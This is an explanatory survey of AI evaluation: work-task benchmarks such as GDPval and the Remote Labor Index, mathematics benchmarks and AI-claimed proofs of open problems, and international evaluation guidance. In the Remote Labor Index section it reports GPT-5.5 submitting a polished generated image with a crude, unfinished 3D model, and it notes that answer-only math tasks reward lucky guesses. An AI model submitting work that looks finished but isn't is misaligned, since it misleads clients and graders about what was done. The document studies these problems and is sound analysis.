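where w is the chance that the model's work is good enough. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes, a check took 109 minutes, and the professional needed 404. With w at 39%, the total is about 360 minutes. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the professional at producing a file, but using it made the whole job only 1.12 times as fast. With GPT-4o, for which w was 12.5%, the job took longer than it would have without AI. On these figures, a model begins to save time once w passes about 28%.

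The score of 74% dates from February 2026. Some later comparisons use GDPval-AA, a version from Artificial Analysis in which an AI judge compares models' work on the public tasks. It reports Elo ratings, a chess system that ranks players by their results against one another. According to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, Claude Opus 5 scored 1861 on the second version of GDPval-AA, over 100 points ahead of Claude Fable 5. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. These ratings compare models only with each other, so they can't be compared with GDPval's original percentages.

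### How the Remote Labor Index works

Scale AI says it and the Center for AI Safety chose freelance work because each project has a clear brief, a price and a finished product, and so shows clearly what an agent can do alone. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork. It dropped those that involved physical labor, contact with the client or a long wait for results, and those with products that its evaluation website couldn't display. That left 43.

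They recruited 358 experienced freelancers and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41. After several rounds of checks, and with some projects from outside Upwork, they had 240 projects in 23 of the categories. Each has a brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable. In one, the client wants a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with a different cut of stone, plus realistic images of it in rose and yellow gold. The projects cost an average of $633 and took professionals an average of 28.9 hours, though half took 11.5 hours or less.

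Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's. They decide whether the AI's work meets the brief at least as well as the professional's, and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the work they had paid for. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass by majority vote. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, but found that a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional.

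The Remote Labor Index reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. Because they rejected nearly all the AI work, agreement would be high even by chance. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time. The researchers separately checked every AI deliverable that had passed, so those acceptances are more reliable. They expect agreement to fall as AI work becomes more complex.

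Manus, the best agent in the first results, completed six projects, or 2.5% of the set. Those six were worth $1,720, about 1.2% of the set's total value. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of all the AI deliverables and missing or unfinished parts in 35.7%. Failures included files that wouldn't open and a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

Claude Fable 5 has the highest score on Scale AI's leaderboard for the index, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, at 15.8%. Claude Opus 4.8 has 8.3% and GPT-5.5 has 6.3%. These scores date from summer 2026, and Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2. With 240 projects, Fable 5's lead is larger than chance would usually produce, but Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 by only five projects. Fable 5's score was first given as 16.1%, based on only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行*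 (2026), a Chinese news report. If the model had failed the other 22 projects, it would still have scored 14.6%.

Better models account for only part of the rise from 2.5%. According to Brand and Burnham, the earliest agents had one hour per project and a budget of $30. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a newer setup with up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The agent also revises each piece of work after a second agent criticizes it as a demanding client would. The center published no score for an older model in this setup, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the setup itself. An earlier round of improvements to the setup seems to have had a limited effect, since Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 3.75% after it.

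The center also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until its average score for older models matched the human average of 3.3%. But the judge scored new models far too high, giving GPT-5.5 17.9% when people gave it 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and unfinished. A judge could discover this only by opening and inspecting the 3D file, which current agents don't do reliably. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

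### Why the two scores are so far apart

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Experts wrote them for the test | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Typical output | Documents and spreadsheets | Images, video, audio and 3D models |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Standard | At least as good as the professional's work, in an expert's view | At least as good, and a reasonable client would accept it |
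| Best first score (2025) | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Later top score | 74% (February 2026) | 15.8% (summer 2026) |

The type of output probably explains most of the gap. Evaluators must be able to judge a Remote Labor Index project by looking or listening, so the set contains a lot of design, animation and architecture. Models are better at text, and many agents couldn't operate the professional software well. The few projects that the first agents completed included written reports and data visualizations, which resemble GDPval's tasks, as well as simple audio and image work.

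The source of the tasks contributes to this difference. OpenAI started with the economy's largest digital occupations, which mostly produce documents. Mazeika and colleagues started with a freelance market and looked beyond software, research and writing, where models were already fairly good. Scores on the two sets of tasks would probably have differed even if the same people had graded both.

Shorter projects would not have raised scores on the Remote Labor Index much. On GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones, but the Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index didn't fall as projects got longer, and may even have risen slightly. Transcribing a piece of music is quick for a skilled person but was still beyond the models, whereas they could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. METR's time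 horizon assumes that longer tasks are harder for models, so it doesn't work for this mix of jobs.

The Remote Labor Index doesn't clearly have a stricter standard than GDPval. Both tests compare models with experienced professionals, and on GDPval a usable document still loses if the expert prefers the professional's version. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index also spent only 11 minutes on each judgment, compared with over an hour for GDPval. A hurried evaluator is more likely to miss a hidden fault than to invent one, so the short checks probably didn't cause the low scores.

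Unlike an ordinary job, both tests give the model everything it needs at the start. Neither lets the model ask the client questions or includes the company policies and half-remembered conversations that an employee relies on. OpenAI measured the effect of missing context by cutting GDPval's requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find figures in the files. GPT-5 did worse on the shortened requests, mainly because it struggled to work out what it hadn't been told.

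Epoch AI built a test from its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, in which models had to gather the context themselves. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% on the institute's rubric. The next month, Epoch tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

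Irrelevant files alone may not hold models back for long. APEX-Agents, a test from the recruitment company Mercor, mixes the files needed for banking, consulting and legal tasks with unrelated ones. The top score was 30% in February. By September it was 75.5%, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, although Mercor had released a new version of the test in the meantime. An AI model grades the tasks against a rubric, and the Remote Labor Index shows that such a judge can be lenient with new models. But the judge in APEX-Agents checks for specific facts, which is easier than judging a 3D design.

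### Which occupations benchmarks leave out

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index cover unusually many kinds of work. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the 1,016 occupations in O\*NET. They sampled tasks from the larger benchmarks and used GPT-5 to match each task to fields of work and to skills. People who checked 90 of the matches mostly agreed with them.

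They found that the tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US jobs. Other fields also involve mostly digital work but hardly appear:

| Field | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

The pattern for skills was similar. Benchmarks concentrated on getting information and working with computers, which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when jobs are weighted by the importance of each skill. They hardly tested dealing with other people, which is part of almost every job. GDPval covered the most skills and tied for the most fields covered, at 47.8%. The Remote Labor Index covered only 21.7% of fields, but Wang and colleagues could see just nine of its projects.

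These figures describe the tasks in benchmarks, not where laboratories spend their money. A benchmark that nobody uses counts as much as SWE-bench if their samples are the same size. Wang and colleagues assume that benchmarks drive the development of agents, but they can't test this with their data. The count does show that a laboratory wanting to improve its model at management would have had very few shared tests to work with.

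### Value or easy grading?

Wang and colleagues blame the imbalance on "methodological convenience," meaning that researchers favor work with clear instructions and easily verified results. Glaese gave much the same reason for SWE-bench Verified's popularity. Once the software is set up, running the tests is simple and fast, needs no human judges, and gives results that companies can compare. Hong, Burnham and Bye likewise say benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade.

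The other explanation is that coding deserves the attention. Programmers were early and willing customers for AI, and better coding agents can help a laboratory with its own research. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, software can also do tasks in many other fields. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis reject the idea that tests should mirror the economy. They argue that AI's effects are very uneven and that many tasks already can't justify the price of the best models. By their reasoning, GDPval is wrong to choose occupations by share of GDP. Their own benchmark, GDPx, leaves out government and real estate and tests fields such as chip design, cybersecurity, finance and AI research.

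The economic value of coding explains why laboratories work on it, but value doesn't explain why benchmarks neglect management and law, which are well paid and mostly digital. The difficulty of grading such work explains that better. A small research group can run automatic tests thousands of times, but few could pay for a year of expert judgment for each model. OpenAI did pay for expert judgment, so a laboratory that cares enough about a kind of work can overcome the difficulty. Easy grading also makes a field more attractive to laboratories, whatever customers would pay, because they can use automatically graded tasks for reinforcement learning as well as testing.

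### When a company writes its own yardstick

OpenAI built GDPval and sells models for the kind of office work it tests, so it could have chosen tasks that suit its product. The tasks are self-contained and precisely described, and a model completes each one in a single attempt. This is close to how people use a chatbot that can read and write files. The tasks exclude conversations with colleagues, specialized private software and knowledge that people pick up on the job. OpenAI lists these as limitations and says it wants later versions to be more interactive.

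In OpenAI's defense, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 beat OpenAI's own models in the original results, and OpenAI ran it through Anthropic's website so that the model could use a new feature for creating files. Outside professionals judged the work, and anyone can use the 220 public tasks. OpenAI also chose the occupations by a published rule, which limits its freedom to pick ones that suit it.

The rule still left choices to OpenAI, which set the cutoffs at 5% of GDP for a sector and 60% digital tasks for an occupation, and used its own model to classify tasks as digital or not. OpenAI also controls the official human grading. In February, Brand and Burnham thought that Claude Opus 4.6 might beat GPT-5.2 Pro's 74%, because Claude had done well on Artificial Analysis's version of the test, but only OpenAI could have run the official evaluation to confirm it. A test can also favor the kind of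 work that all chatbot companies hope to sell, even if a competitor gets the top score.

Independent tests don't fully solve this problem. Scale AI and Mercor both do business with AI laboratories, and each benefits if its test becomes important. Having several tests helps because their makers have different interests. Anyone who saw only GDPval in early 2026 might have thought that AI was close to doing most digital work, and the Remote Labor Index was a strong reason to doubt it.

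So far, GDPval has most clearly influenced other evaluators. Artificial Analysis adapted it, and SemiAnalysis built GDPx partly in reaction to it. Glaese also cited it as an example when the podcast's host asked how to grade the less tangible qualities of code. The host suggested taking the same approach to coding tests, which Glaese called interesting but slower and more complex than running automatic tests. There is less evidence that GDPval changed how laboratories train models. Yann Dubois of OpenAI said in an interview, published as The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, that the company had moved away from focusing on competitions, at a time when it had begun to trust its models with much of its own work. GDPval may have contributed to that change, but a simpler explanation is that customers were paying for useful work.

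## Mathematics: from contest problems to famous open questions

A program can check the answer to most contest mathematics problems immediately, whereas an expert needs more than an hour to make a single comparison in GDPval. This is a large part of why mathematics appeals to AI laboratories. Their tests have moved from school problems to contest problems, then to research-level problems with known answers, and in 2026 to questions that nobody had been able to answer. The last step started an argument with mathematicians, many of whom think the laboratories are measuring the wrong thing.

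### From final answers to proofs

As models mastered the grade-school problems in GSM8K, researchers relied more on MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from American high-school contests. In the 2021 paper that introduced MATH, the best model solved 6.9% of the problems. By late 2024 OpenAI's o1 was solving about 95% of a 500-problem sample from MATH, and laboratories had begun to report scores on AIME, a harder contest. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a blind guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right.

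Like automatically graded coding tasks, such problems are as useful for reinforcement learning as for testing, because a program can check the final number without anyone reading the working. But a right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. If a problem asks for the largest possible value of an expression, a model can try a few cases, spot a pattern and guess. If the guess is right, it earns the same reward as a model that proved the answer.

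The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world championship for school students, sets six problems that require proofs, each worth seven points. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The systems then spent up to three days on a single problem, while contestants get four and a half hours for three problems. A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35, enough for gold. They wrote their proofs in ordinary English within the contest's time limits. The IMO's own graders marked Google's answers, while OpenAI had former medalists mark its models' answers.

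Both models solved the same five problems, so the contest couldn't show which was better. An Olympiad problem also has a solution that a gifted teenager can find in an afternoon, so a gold medal is weak evidence that a model could help with research.

### How FrontierMath works

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024 to test models on harder mathematics, and the leading models solved less than 2% of the problems. According to Our World in Data (2026), experts wrote the full set of 350 new problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. Tiers 1 to 3 contained 300 problems, and Tier 4 contained 50 exceptionally difficult ones. A model can run Python programs while it works, and submits its final answer as Python code. It gets one point for a correct answer and none otherwise. All but 12 of the problems are private, which keeps them out of most training data.

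Answers in this design can be graded automatically, like those in a school contest, but guessing is nearly useless because they tend to be long numbers or other complicated objects. The design shares the contests' weakness that a model can find the answer without a proof. It also leaves out most of what mathematicians do, because few research questions have a numerical answer.

Errors in such difficult problems are hard to spot. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a log of corrections, describes a public problem with a mistake in its wording. Several models had answered 281,718,171,540, which was correct for the problem as written but not as its author intended it. Epoch also corrected the wording of a Tier 4 problem and retested every model that had scored over 10% on that tier. Only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved the corrected problem.

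In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro raised the Tier 4 record from 19% to 31%, a difference of six problems out of 48. Scores since June are on a second version, so they aren't directly comparable. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, that version has 338 problems, 43 of them in Tier 4. Two of the 43 are public, which leaves 41 for the main score. If a model solves half of them, the standard error is

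√(0.5 × 0.5 / 41) ≈ 7.8 percentage points

so Tier 4 can show that models are improving but can't reliably rank two that are close.

### OpenAI's funding and access

Epoch did not disclose OpenAI's funding when it launched FrontierMath. On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25%, and around the same time Epoch added an acknowledgment of OpenAI's support to its paper. In January 2025 someone pointed out on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying, or that OpenAI could see their work. Some said they might not have taken part if they had known.

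Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract barred it from naming OpenAI until around the time of o3's launch, and he said it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He confirmed that OpenAI had most of the problems and solutions, but said it had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch later explained that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned. For 50 of these, OpenAI would receive the questions without the solutions, so that Epoch could check whether a model did suspiciously better on the rest.

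Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%. The released model was not the one from December, and OpenAI may have used a stronger harness, more compute and an easier selection of problems, so the low score does not necessarily reflect badly on OpenAI. Access can also help a laboratory that keeps its promise, because a team that knows the problems can see which branches of mathematics come up or choose settings that happen to suit them. A held-out set is a much better safeguard than a verbal agreement, because outsiders can look at the result.

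The secrecy about the sponsor's interest did the most damage. Raters and contestants can allow for such an interest if they know about it, but it was kept from the mathematicians whose reputations made FrontierMath credible.

### Problems without an answer key

Epoch also runs FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved problems. Specialists and purpose-built programs check any proposed solution. An open problem has no answer for a model to memorize, and mathematicians usually chose it long before any AI company had a stake in it. A solved problem is also easier for the public to understand than a percentage score. Many general news outlets reported on the Riemann hypothesis, including Euronews in *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026), but few covered Tier 4.

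An open problem can serve as a benchmark only once, though, because its solution is soon public, so two laboratories can't easily compare models on it. A success shows that a model and its helpers could do something no one had done before, but a failure shows almost nothing, since the problem may be impossible with known methods. If a laboratory announces only its successes, readers can't tell how many other problems it tried.

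OpenAI moved to this measure in earnest in September 2026. It had begun training a new internal model on August 28. By September 21, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems in addition to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Navier–Stokes is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. OpenAI wrote that the speed of progress had surprised its mathematicians.

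On October 6 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it reported progress on roughly 9% of them. OpenAI had spent millions of dollars on computing for Navier–Stokes, but the average result in the October release took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which anyone can buy, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) notes that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent. These details make the release much more informative as an evaluation than a list of successes alone, though the 9% success rate still depends on which 4,000 problems OpenAI picked.

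The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that one had a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two relied on the same construction. Three out of 722 is a small share, but it counts only the errors found within a day. OpenAI had supplied Lean versions of many, but not all, of the proofs. A complete Lean proof would have exposed the mistake before publication, because Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow.

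### The Riemann hypothesis and the invariant subspace problem

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are spread out. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and a standard formula predicts about 78,628, which is 130 too many. If the hypothesis is true, the error below any number x greater than 2,657 is always less than

√x × ln x / 8π

which is about 550 when x is one million. Mathematicians had proved a great many theorems that begin by assuming the hypothesis.

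On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He published it as a Lean program of about 17 million lines. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. The next day, independent mathematicians from the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, two groups that develop Lean and its library of mathematics, ran the proof through several checking programs, and it passed (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026).

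Lean can't check whether the theorem in the file is the one people care about. Yates (2026) pointed out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, on the day of the announcement, that experts would have to confirm this. That is a small job compared with reading 17 million lines, because people need to read only the statement and the definitions it uses.

The result is less clear as a measure of what Claude can do alone. Alpöge says that he guided the search, moving from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. In the terms used for other evaluations, a professional mathematician was part of the harness. Nobody knows how far Claude would have got with a less skilled partner, or Alpöge with a weaker model.

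Anthropic's next result involved less human help. On December 2 the company published a paper, credited to an internal Claude model, that settles the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that moves every point of a space to another point in a regular way. In a space with finitely many complex dimensions, and at least two, every operator maps at least one line into itself. An infinite-dimensional Hilbert space extends ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on such a space must also map some closed subspace into itself, other than the whole space and the single point zero. The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing a bounded operator that maps no such subspace into itself.

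*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent check of this proof. The auditors rebuilt the Lean version from scratch and ran it through three separate checkers. They also confirmed that the formal statement was about Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians already had counterexamples in Banach spaces, a broader class, so an error in the definitions could have made an old result look like a breakthrough.

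*5 страниц против столетия исследований* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the paper is five pages long. A specialist can read it in one sitting. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt to make the Riemann proof readable passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Lean's result is the same for both proofs, even though one is far harder to read.

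### The Fields medalists' declaration

By then mathematicians had objected to their problems being used as tests. On September 11, about a week after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields, but argue that the companies' push to solve such problems "as a benchmark" harms mathematics, because "solving problems is only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

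In their account, the solution of a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas until a graduate student could learn them from a textbook, and some eventually became tools that everyone uses. Supervisors also give students problems mainly to develop their skills. If a company delivers the answer directly, the field gets the sign of progress without the progress it used to indicate. This is close to Goodhart's law, except that outsiders, rather than the mathematicians, made the proxy a target for machines after people had relied on it for centuries.

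The signatories also object to how the companies announce results, because rushing out papers leaves no time to isolate the new methods or credit the earlier work they draw on, which raises questions of plagiarism. They argue that an idea from an AI model becomes fully part of mathematics only if people choose to develop it and pass it on. They don't ask for a ban, and they expect that AI could also speed up real understanding. They write that whether it does will depend largely on the people who control the technology.

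More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration by September 16. *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026) presents it as part of growing alarm among mathematicians. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June, had already called for action on AI in mathematical research. Harris (2026), who helped write the Leiden Declaration, described in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* a shared worry that industry publicity was spreading a distorted picture of what mathematicians are trying to do.

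### Replies from laboratories and mathematicians

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, answered that the medalists' objections "will not age well". He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that standards of understanding have always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, a landmark of the last century, fills thousands of pages that no single person can fully absorb, and mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they haven't digested. He would also consider it a discovery if celebrated problems turned out to be easy for machines.

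The Riemann proof supports part of this. All the theorems that assumed the hypothesis now hold without that assumption, whether or not anyone can follow the proof's 17 million lines. But Nguyen's comparison with satellite navigation, which spares travelers from working out their longitude, is weaker, because engineers understand how the satellites work even if travelers don't. There may so far be no one who understands the Riemann proof.

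M. Levent Doğan, a researcher at LMU Munich, agrees with the medalists about understanding but finds the declaration unsatisfying. Universities hire people by their publication lists, and departments count papers and citations. Doğan thinks it is strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for being good at producing it, and regrets that 25 of the most influential people in the field didn't use the occasion to propose a different system.

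Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medalist, refused to sign the letter for another reason. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026), he argues that mathematicians lie on a spectrum from those who solve problems to gain understanding to those who seek understanding to solve problems. He is closer to the second group and doesn't want to be told that his temperament is wrong. He discloses that OpenAI has given him free early access to models but has never paid him.

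Gowers gives a good example for the other side. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and started by writing out the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, and these by 6 and 6. He found that taking differences of nth powers repeatedly always leads to a constant, n × (n − 1) × … × 1. The attempt brought him no closer to a proof, and a benchmark would have scored it as zero, but because of it he later understood the theory of such sequences far better than he would have otherwise.

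OpenAI responds that it has to keep testing unreleased models on mathematics to build better tools for scientists sooner. It has also promised to pay for workshops and conferences where people study major results by AI. Neither point fully answers the medalists' objection, because a company could build tools for mathematicians without announcing solutions to their best-known problems. The workshops would at least direct some money toward understanding the results.

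### Could anyone measure understanding?

Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, has made the most specific proposal. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), a guest post on Tao's blog, he suggests that universities give "motivated explanations" the kind of credit they have given to new proofs. A motivated explanation answers the question "how would you think of that?" A proof usually begins with definitions, but a motivated explanation may introduce a new definition only after the reader has met the problem it solves. The writer can start with a simple idea that is wrong and show how its failure leads to a better one.

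Sanderson suggests a rough test, asking whether the reader can see where each new idea came from. He admits that the answer isn't a clean yes or no, and that "there will never be Lean for motivated explanations". He also acknowledges that his career makes the proposal look self-serving, though he works outside the universities whose rewards he wants to change.

His proposal is a way to judge people's work, but a laboratory could adapt it to models. Mathematicians could rate a model's explanations without knowing who wrote them, much as professionals rate documents in GDPval, and the process would be just as slow and expensive. They might also disagree more, since an explanation that seems natural to one specialist can be unclear to another. In a less subjective test, two groups of graduate students could study different explanations of the same theorem and then try related problems they hadn't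 seen. That would measure whether the explanations helped people understand, though it would take weeks and wouldn't show much about whether the model itself understood anything.

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), which nine mathematicians formed in September, notes that mathematicians who write important papers normally give talks about them and answer colleagues' questions. This older test is likely to expose someone who doesn't understand a proof. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) warns that a person can now obtain an argument from a model without being able to understand it, check it or take responsibility for it. No laboratory publishes a score for any of these things. Until one does, open problems will remain the more attractive target, because success on them is easy to recognize.

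### What mathematicians have changed

After the declaration, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an advisory board, but they set up an independent group, AGMAI, instead. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, stresses that its members take no money from AI companies and are free to criticize them. Hairer had signed the declaration and Gowers had not, so the group includes both sides of the dispute. AGMAI asked mathematicians how AI laboratories should release results and received over 600 replies.

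OpenAI followed much of the mathematicians' advice on publication, including by giving more detail about how it had obtained the results. But it rejected their most far-reaching request, that laboratories "stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models".

Mathematicians' own habits may change more. In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) includes suggestions on reviewing and hiring that departments could adopt immediately. It recommends that universities change their incentives as the value of different kinds of work shifts, that journals and archives make room for exposition and databases, and that mathematicians build shared libraries of formal proofs. Doğan had asked for much of this. These are still only recommendations, and the report warns that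 carrying them out would mean extra work for faculty.

Gowers leads a group in Cambridge that tried to work out how people prove theorems, so that computers could be made to do it the same way. Language models now prove theorems without any of the group's insights, and he writes that one of the group's main motivations has disappeared. He still thinks that how people find proofs is worth studying for its own sake.

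It is harder to show that open problems redirected AI research. OpenAI was surprised by its model's progress, which suggests that the ability came largely from general improvements and that the company noticed it by trying the model on famous problems. The money OpenAI then spent on Navier–Stokes and the competition that followed are clearer effects. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a stronger solution to Navier–Stokes than OpenAI's. The laboratories mostly used these problems to show what their models could already do. Mathematicians have had to reconsider what to work on and which work deserves credit.

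## Common rules for evaluations: what institutes and researchers can agree on

Epoch AI, METR, ARC Prize and OpenAI each test models by their own rules, and several disputes about scores turned out to be about those rules. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, agreed on a first set of common rules, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It gives voluntary advice to third-party evaluators, meaning testers who neither built the model nor plan to use it.

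### How the network wrote its guidance

The network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China isn't a member, though its companies make many of the best open models. The members founded the group in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They dropped "safety" from the name after a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, when the UK became coordinator, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

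*International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a February 2026 post from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists eight points that ten members agreed on. For example, evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they begin, report their uncertainty, and consider how a model behaves in different languages. Members could probably agree on these points because hardly anyone would object to them. The post also lists five open questions. Members hadn't settled whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, which measures to put first when money is short, or what to keep secret. They also didn't know how best to test a whole product instead of the model inside it, or how flexible a standard report template should be.

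The full guidance was ready for a meeting in Seoul in July. The members built on AI 800-2, draft guidance from the US standards institute, NIST. NIST had opened the draft for comment in January with the notice *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

The agreement covers only existing tests that a program or another model can grade. It leaves out tests of agents, safeguards and expert-level work, as well as studies of how much a model helps people. It therefore fits MMLU and GSM8K best and excludes most of what SWE-bench, METR's time horizon and GDPval measure. The network argues that many of its practices also apply to agents. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names agents as a priority for the next round.

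### What it says on elicitation and reporting

The network warns against too little elicitation, and also against tuning the prompt on the same questions used for the final score, which makes the model look better than it is. Suppose a tester tries 20 equally good prompts, and chance typically moves each score by three points, independently of the others. The highest-scoring prompt will on average look between five and six points better than it is.

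Like METR, the network advises using separate questions for tuning and for the final score, and it adds a third set of two to five questions for free experimentation. The tester tunes prompts and settings on 70% to 80% of the total and keeps the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. This makes the final score less precise, which matters most for a small benchmark. If a test has 200 questions and the tester keeps 50 for the final score, a score of 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, twice what it would be on the full set. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that someone with a very large set can use a smaller share for tuning.

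The guidance includes reporting rules throughout rather than in a separate chapter. Evaluators should give error margins, keep complete logs, and record the model version, the settings and any prompts they tried and dropped. They should also name the company that hosted the model, because hosts may run the same model in a compressed form that performs worse. To catch this, the network recommends comparing the model's scores on the small experimental set with the developer's published scores. With five questions, that check would reveal a badly broken setup but not a ten-point drop in score.

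Canada's contribution covers reporting more fully. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a companion post on a Canadian government site, proposes that evaluators disclose at least the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the result, and any conflict of interest. The last item would have required Epoch AI to disclose OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath from the start. The post also recommends withholding dangerous technical data, working methods for getting around safeguards, and some of the test questions, so that developers can't train on those questions. It doesn't specify how many questions to withhold.

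### Duties in Europe and advice in the United States

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, is closer to law. It is meant for developers of the most advanced models, which its drafters assumed would be 5 to 15 companies. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show some other way that it complies with the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission can enforce these duties from August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

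Companies that sign the code promise "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". They have to match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, and give it the kind of tools it will have in real use. Their testers should get enough time, and the code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases. Testers should also get access to the version with the fewest safeguards, because otherwise a test may measure only refusals, as OpenAI found with gpt-oss.

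The company then reports to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models. It has to explain how it elicited the model's abilities, how the scores compare with any human baselines, and how much access outside evaluators had. It also has to supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples give an idea of the tasks but are poor protection against errors. If a fault affects one task in ten, the chance that it appears in the samples is

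1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

The AI Office can ask for more, and would need to do so to find faults like those in SWE-bench.

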